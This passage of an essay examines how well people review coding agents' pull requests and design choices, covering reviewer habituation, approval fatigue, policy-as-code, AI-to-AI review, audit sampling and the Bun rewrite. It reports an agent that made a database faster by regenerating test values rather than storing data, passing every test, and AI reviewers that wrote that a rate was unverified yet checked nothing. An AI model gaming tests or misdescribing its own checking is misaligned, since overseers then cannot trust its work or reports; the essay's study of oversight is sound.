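Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, to 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying the two gives a total of 1.0 to 1.3 times the original number of comments. The calculation is rough, because it combines a median with pooled rates, but it fits the company's result of about three commented reviews per reviewer per month. People seem to be commenting about as much as before, but on much more code. Some of the fall in the comment rate may be harmless, since AI-written code can be wordier and AI reviewers may now make the routine comments.

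Bodkin and colleagues also looked at 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of the changes from such accounts in early 2024 and fewer than 30% in the later period. The later figure is 40% when counting only repositories active throughout. The accounts were selected for volume, not AI use, so this mainly shows that very large output gets less review.

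### Do reviewers relax with practice?

Reviewers may also change their habits as they see more of an agent's work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, across 11,429 reviews. The approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the most experience than in the tenth where they had the least. Inline comments fell by 22%, and the approval rate rose most among the reviewers whose commenting fell most.

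The researchers interpret the pattern as habituation, in which reviewers approve by reflex as their workload grows. Easier changes don't seem to explain it, because their median size stayed flat. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient in general, since approval of people's changes fell in the same repositories.

Reviewers may also have good reason to approve more and comment less over time. A reviewer who has handled thirty agent changes may have learned which tasks the agent does well, or written a better context file. To test whether reviewers have become less careful, researchers could plant the same faults in early and late pull requests and count how many each reviewer catches.

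This result and that of Agarwal and colleagues could both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as opposites. They measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers did. Projects could be reviewing more of their agents' changes but examining each one less closely, much as the company's reviewers did.

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter than this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking them matching questions about human and AI-authored pull requests. Of these practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one.

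These survey answers describe what people believe they do, which may differ from what they do on a busy day. A reviewer could sincerely hold AI code to a higher standard and still approve most of it without comment when her queue has doubled. The questions also covered changes as a whole, and someone who demands more evidence that an upload page works isn't necessarily asking whether it uses the right storage company.

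### Why design decisions are easy to miss

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's developer does read the pull request for the invoice page. It changes 400 lines, one of which sets the storage region to us-east-1. The diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, includes the option the agent chose but not alternatives such as Frankfurt, the hosting company's storage service or the server's disk. To object, she has to recognise that the line was a choice and think of the alternatives herself.

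Some of an agent's decisions leave no line in the diff for a reviewer to comment on. For example, if the agent decides that a site doesn't need a queue, the diff has no queue in it and the tests still pass.

A reviewer who finds a colleague's choice strange can ask about it, and the colleague can often remember which alternatives they rejected. The reviewer can question an agent too, but its explanation is weak evidence of why it made the choice. Agarwal and colleagues found this complaint and similar ones in blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. They used a language model to label passages in a sample of 3,100 documents, then used the labels to build, by hand, a theory of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

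Two parts of the theory bear on design decisions. Polished code makes reviewers less wary, so they read it less closely. Code without a known rationale takes longer to review, because reviewers have to work out what it was meant to achieve before they can judge whether it does. The theory also includes an opposing effect, which is that people who distrust AI code read it more carefully. The theory is based on what practitioners say, and the researchers haven't tested it.

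Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues that supports part of the argument. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Each task was a single revision with a right answer. Design decisions often have several acceptable answers, which probably makes a poor choice even harder to spot.

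Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests into 12 themes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers often commented on documentation, code style, testing, security and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Some comments on refactoring probably concern the program's structure, but the categories as described don't show how often anyone questioned a library or a service.

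Duma and colleagues also couldn't draw a stable boundary between technical feedback and remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so they merged the two. A comment in their data may therefore be a long objection to the choice of database or a single word of thanks.

None of these studies isolates design decisions, so there is no measurement of how often reviewers catch poor ones. An experiment could measure this by giving reviewers working pull requests, some with a planted bug and some with an unsuitable service or structure, along with the facts about the firm that make it unsuitable. If reviewers caught, say, 60% of the bugs but only 15% of the design problems, ordinary review statistics would greatly overstate how well people oversee agents' choices.

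Bodkin and colleagues argue that it is meaningless to approve AI-written work without understanding it. They propose independent audits in which developers explain a change's design and trade-offs without AI help. In such an audit, the firm's developer might be able to explain how the upload page works but not why the files are in Virginia.

### Approving an action is not reviewing a design

Developers can also review an agent's work one action at a time, before any pull request exists. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command or edit a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

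Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and should be approved, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A test with dangerous commands gives more direct evidence. According to the software company Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Even so, people who miss most dangerous commands are unlikely to compare one upload library with another.

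When a coding agent asks to install a package, the user is deciding only whether the command may run. It makes sense for her to approve a reputable package whether or not she would have chosen it. If the agent edits twelve files, she may approve twelve edits without seeing the design as a whole. Counting those approvals as reviewed decisions would greatly overstate her involvement.

New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and they grant it more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's report on a study by Anthropic. With automatic mode as the default, fewer people will see individual actions.

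Claude Code can write a plan before it starts changing files, and Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. A plan gives the developer a better opportunity to disagree because it is short, arrives before the work is done and may name the storage service. The 39% doesn't measure how often the agent's choices differ from what users would choose, though, because some users will have rejected a plan only to add something small or rethink the task. A plan can also leave out the region, and then the developer has no chance to object to that choice.

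## Can human review keep up as agents write more?

A hypothetical team of ten developers merges 50 pull requests a week and spends 15 hours reviewing them. If each pull request contains six design decisions, the team has an average of three minutes to review each decision. Six is about the rate in Fang and colleagues' test, where an agent and a second model together listed 262 decisions in 40 small tasks.

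If agents double their output and total review time stays the same, the average time per decision falls from three minutes to a minute and a half. Reviewers could instead keep spending three minutes on each decision they review and skip half of the decisions. This is closer to what happened at the company He and colleagues studied, where the load on each reviewer doubled.

The fifteen hours could increase, because ten developers work about 400 hours a week in total and agents free some of the time the developers used to spend writing code. The table shows how long they would need to examine every decision.

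| Pull requests a week | Design decisions | Hours at 3 minutes each | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 15 | 150 |
| 100 | 600 | 30 | 300 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 60 | 600 |

If each pull request takes three minutes to review, the team could keep up through several doublings of output, but three minutes is barely enough to see what the agent chose. If each takes half an hour, the time allowed in the delegation example, review would fill the whole working week at 133 pull requests, only 2.7 times the original output.

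*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) states that review time limits how much an agent can speed up a task. If the task takes H minutes by hand and checking the agent's version takes V minutes, the speedup can't exceed H/V, however quickly the agent works. In OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so a workflow in which they review everything can be at most 3.7 times as fast. A team that wants a larger speedup has to check less or check faster.

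### Choosing what to look at

Reviewers can check less by concentrating on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a focus group of 22 practitioners and researchers, held at a software conference in Germany in July 2026. The participants agreed that oversight should depend on how critical a decision is, meaning how uncertain it is and how hard it would be to change. One was willing to accept things he didn't fully understand if he could estimate the "blast radius", the amount of damage a mistake could do.

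Suppose the invented team's output has doubled to 600 decisions a week, and 30 of them are critical. Spending 20 minutes on each critical decision takes 10 of the 15 review hours. That leaves the reviewers 5 hours to find those 30, or 30 seconds for each of the 600 decisions.

That is long enough to notice a new database, but probably not to notice that the region "us-east-1" matters, because its importance depends on a contract the reviewer may never have seen. Reviewers can't rely on the agent to pick out the decisions that matter either, since it hadn't reported 44% of the decisions in Fang and colleagues' test.

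Sorting decisions by how hard they are to change later is easier than sorting them by uncertainty, because that difficulty depends mostly on the type of decision. A script could send a person every change that edits an infrastructure file, adds a supplier, widens access rights or alters how the program stores customers' data. The script would catch the choice of storage region but miss the agent's decision not to build the queue, and probably also a database query that doesn't check whose invoice it fetches.

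Triage may also erode the knowledge reviewers need to do it well. The focus group discussed "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of understanding when people accept an AI's decisions without thinking them through. A reviewer who has examined only one decision in twenty for a year will know less about the system and be worse at spotting which of the next 600 decisions are unusual.

### Rules that a program enforces

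A team can save reviewers some work by writing a decision down once as a rule and having a program enforce it. For infrastructure, this is called policy as code. *ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) describes Open Policy Agent, the most common tool, which can check a Terraform plan against written rules before anything gets built. HashiCorp's Sentinel does the same and lets a company decide whether breaking a rule triggers a warning or blocks the change.

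ARPACCINO is itself an AI system that turns ordinary sentences into such rules. When the researchers told it to allow only virtual machines with 4 cores, it wrote a rule that rejects any machine in the plan with a different number. Applying the rule takes none of a reviewer's time and always gives the same answer. Lists of approved packages and YUL's block on outdated versions work in much the same way.

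Somebody still has to check that the rule does what its author intended. Open Policy Agent can confirm only that a rule is valid code, so Romeo and colleagues have an expert accept or reject each one before it takes effect. Their own example could use another review, because it checks only the machines in the plan's main module and would miss a machine that the project defines in a submodule.

The bookkeeping firm would make a worse mistake if its developer heard that customers' documents must stay in Germany and wrote a rule that allows only Amazon's Frankfurt region. The rule would block Virginia but let the agent use S3 in Frankfurt, although the contract allows only the German hosting company. A reviewer who saw that the location check had passed might then be less likely to ask about the location.

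*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between what people want and what they have written down the requirement gap. It argues that nobody can certify that the gap is closed, partly because people can often judge a result they see but can't state the general rule behind their judgement. In one example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. Nobody had thought to write that the database must store what its users give it, and the agent made it six times as fast by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. This version passed every correctness test.

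They propose continually revising the requirements to add what people learn when they reject something in real use. This should keep the same departure from happening twice, but even one is too many under the firm's contract.

### Records of each decision

Reviewers could judge a choice faster if they could see the alternatives. An architecture decision record, a short text file usually kept with the code, explains what somebody chose and why. Several participants in the focus group use AI to write these records, and some find that the records also help agents remember earlier decisions.

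A one-line record such as "Invoices: S3 in Virginia. Alternatives: Frankfurt, our hosting company, the server's disk" would show the developer that there was a choice. But if agents wrote a record for each of the invented team's 600 decisions, reading them at a minute each would take 10 of the 15 hours. The team could ask for records of critical decisions only, but then the agent would have to recognise which ones are critical.

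The reasons an agent records for a choice may not be what caused it, as with any explanation from a model, but they can still be useful as claims to check. If the agent records that the firm has no agreement about where documents are kept, the owner can correct that if it's wrong, even if something else made the agent choose Amazon.

### Reviewers that are also AI

AI reviewers are cheap and typically respond within minutes. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026, and detected an AI review on 248,641 (8.8%) of them. In 208,145 of those, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. GitHub's Copilot reviewed about 96% of its own AI-reviewed pull requests, while other companies' products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's.

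A reviewer with the same defaults as the author has little reason to question them. If a model usually puts storage in Virginia, another copy of it reviewing the code probably won't flag that choice. The GitHub data can't show whether this happens, because one product can run several models and two products can run the same one. Three of the four products that both write and review changes left 58 to 65% more comments on average when reviewing their own. Most of that difference came from a few heavily discussed changes, and the number of comments doesn't show whether reviewers questioned any design decisions.

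Using a different company's model might help with shared defaults, but not with missing information, such as the firm's contract. Krentsel and colleagues point out that extra reviewing agents can't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared what happened to 3,109 of agents' pull requests after different kinds of review. The table covers the 2,456 that received comments but no formal approval, dismissal or request for changes.

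| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| More AI tools than people | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| More people than AI tools | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI tools can't effectively replace human reviewers. The 23-point gap between the first and last rows is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that human review caused more merges, because maintainers choose which changes to comment on. If they comment on the changes they care about, they might merge 68% of those and 45% of the rest even if no comment affected a decision.

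Merging is also a poor measure of review, since a good reviewer sometimes stops a bad change. "AI tools only" means that only AI tools left comments, so a person may still have read the changes.

The researchers suspect that useless comments lead people to abandon pull requests. In 59 of the 98 closed pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, fewer than a third of the comments concerned a serious problem. The researchers didn't calculate the same figure for merged pull requests, which might have had as many useless comments.

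### How many clean audits are enough?

A team that can't check every decision can check a random sample. If agents get a share q of decisions wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − q)^k. If q is 1% and k is 300, that chance is about 5%. So a team that audits 300 decisions and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. In general, showing that the error rate is below q takes about 3/q audited decisions with no errors, which is 60 for a rate of 5% and 3,000 for 0.1%. If one of the 300 decisions is wrong, the team can only claim a rate below about 1.6% at the same confidence.

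At 20 minutes each, 300 audits would take 100 hours, nearly seven weeks of the invented team's reviewing time. The result would cover only the kind of work the team sampled. The team would also have to repeat the audits after changing models, because a new model may behave differently. Sampling works poorly for rare decisions. The bookkeeping firm might choose a storage region once in several years, so it will never have 300 such choices to audit. The auditor also has to know what counts as wrong, and a developer who hasn't seen the contract would have no reason to reject S3 in Frankfurt.

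How low the rate must be depends on the stakes. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above

q† = κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there, R is the time needed to repair it at that point, and c is the time it costs later if nobody finds it. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and c at 10 hours, q† is 0.85%, and a team would need 352 clean audits before it could safely stop checking.

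Stopping a review too early can let many errors through, as an experiment by Lijo shows. The reviewers were copies of an AI model, claude-sonnet-5-5, not people. Each received a brief with nine financial figures and could look up the true ones, at a stated 3 minutes per lookup. A missed error meant 10 hours lost. Of the 40 briefs, 12 contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who were told the true error rate of 30% caught all 12. Those told it was 3% made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed 9 of the 12, so 22.5% of all the briefs went out with an error.

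Skipping the checks made sense given what the reviewers had been told. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing 10 hours is an average loss of only 18 minutes. But the reviewers were relying on a false number, and any reviewer that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it.

A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. Seven wrong figures still passed review, and in 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. This mismatch between what reviewers wrote and what they did is another reason not to trust the explanations in decision records without checking them.

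People may behave differently, since nobody tells them the exact cost of each check. Lijo compares his result with an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without GPT-4 took 38 minutes, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26 minutes, but only 60% got the right answer. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much or felt that little was at stake.

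### If rewriting becomes cheap

This checking matters less if agents can cheaply undo a wrong choice. The best example so far is the rewrite of Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude working at once did it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices.

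Sumner writes that, until very recently, choosing a language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. Willison (2026) quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of HashiCorp, making the broader point that programming languages used to be a form of lock-in but increasingly are not.

*How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, a guide by Anthropic (2026), describes a second case. Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of the company's teams, turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He ran the whole migration three times and threw away the first two results. Anthropic writes that the worst case is now that "you delete the branch and try again". The company sells the models that do this work, but the Rust version of Bun has run inside Claude Code since June.

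By Lijo's formula, if a missed mistake took 1 hour to repair instead of 10, checking would become worthwhile at an error rate of 10% rather than 0.85%, and 29 clean audits would be enough instead of 352. At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, rewriting a 20,000-line website would cost roughly $6,000. If repairs were this easy, many teams could reasonably let agents choose and fix whatever turned out badly.

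Bun was an unusually good candidate, however. Its tests contain more than a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and the new version. Anthropic considers having tests that work on both versions a prerequisite. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why tests that missed so many bugs in the old code should be enough for a million new lines that nobody had reviewed.

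Kelley has a point, since at least 19 new faults got past the tests, though the team has since fixed them all. But Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, and two AI reviewers examined every line. The tests also only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, which is easier than finding every bug. That is a weakness if the old behaviour needs to change, because a faithful port of the bookkeeping site, for example, would pass every test and still send invoices to Virginia.

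Sumner also kept Bun's architecture, so he reversed one design decision and kept most of the others. Krieger's version was a redesign, which suggests that agents can change a program's structure too. He had no ready-made tests for it, so he compared the two versions in seven realistic scenarios and had Claude write more tests.

Data, contracts and outside users are harder to move than code. An agent could rewrite the firm's upload page for another storage service in an afternoon. Someone would still have to copy two years of invoices, check that none were missing, keep the site working in the meantime and delete the old copies. Customers may have saved links to the old addresses, and their own software may expect invoices in the old format. If the storage contract has a notice period, writing the code faster doesn't shorten it. The firm would also still have broken its promise to keep the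 documents elsewhere, because Amazon held them for two years.

Bun avoided most of these problems because it keeps no customer data and the new version was meant to behave like the old one. Even so, its users waited 14 weeks between 14 May, when Sumner merged the Rust code, and 20 August, when Bun (2026) announced the stable release. The release also included many new features, so the rewrite may not have caused the whole delay.

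The review backlog has also grown. Tero Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, reports more than 5,000 open pull requests and quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Piirainen is a frustrated user, but one would expect such a backlog when writing a change takes much less effort than reviewing it.

Easy rewriting also doesn't help until somebody notices that a choice was wrong. Anyone who ran into Bun's crashes could see them, but the location of the firm's invoices isn't visible, so the harm continues until someone asks where they are.

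### What architects would keep for people

Nobody could have read all of Bun's million new lines in 11 days. Sumner spent much of his time working on the instructions the agents followed and checking whether the AI reviewers were enforcing them. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the process that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

Participants in the focus group expected more work of this kind. They called it "harness engineering", using "harness" to mean everything around a model that guides and checks it, including a company's written rules. They largely agreed that people should still make the main architectural decisions, be responsible for the result, and write the rules that agents must follow. One participant's organisation has a short document of such rules that only people may edit. AI can suggest options and compare them, but people make the final choice.

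Writing a few pages of rules takes much less time than reviewing 600 decisions a week, so people could probably keep up with the writing. Checking the rules is harder than writing them. Participants said they could judge a harness only by what it produced, and van Heesch and colleagues add that good results may simply mean the task was easy or the model was capable.

There is also a limit to how much one person can be held responsible for. One participant said that "the AI did it" should never be an acceptable explanation. Another doubted that people would accept a single person answering for a huge system, and saw two alternatives: the AI's maker pays for the damage, or the company employs enough people to oversee the system properly.

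These opinions come from people who care a great deal about architecture. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 worked in universities, and only one rated themselves an expert in architecture. The discussion shows what they want to leave to people, but it doesn't show whether people would choose better than agents.

The bookkeeping firm has no architect to follow this advice. One participant said that people who build software by prompting skip designing the architecture, and that whoever built the harness has in effect done it for them. For the firm, that would mostly be the company that makes its coding agent.
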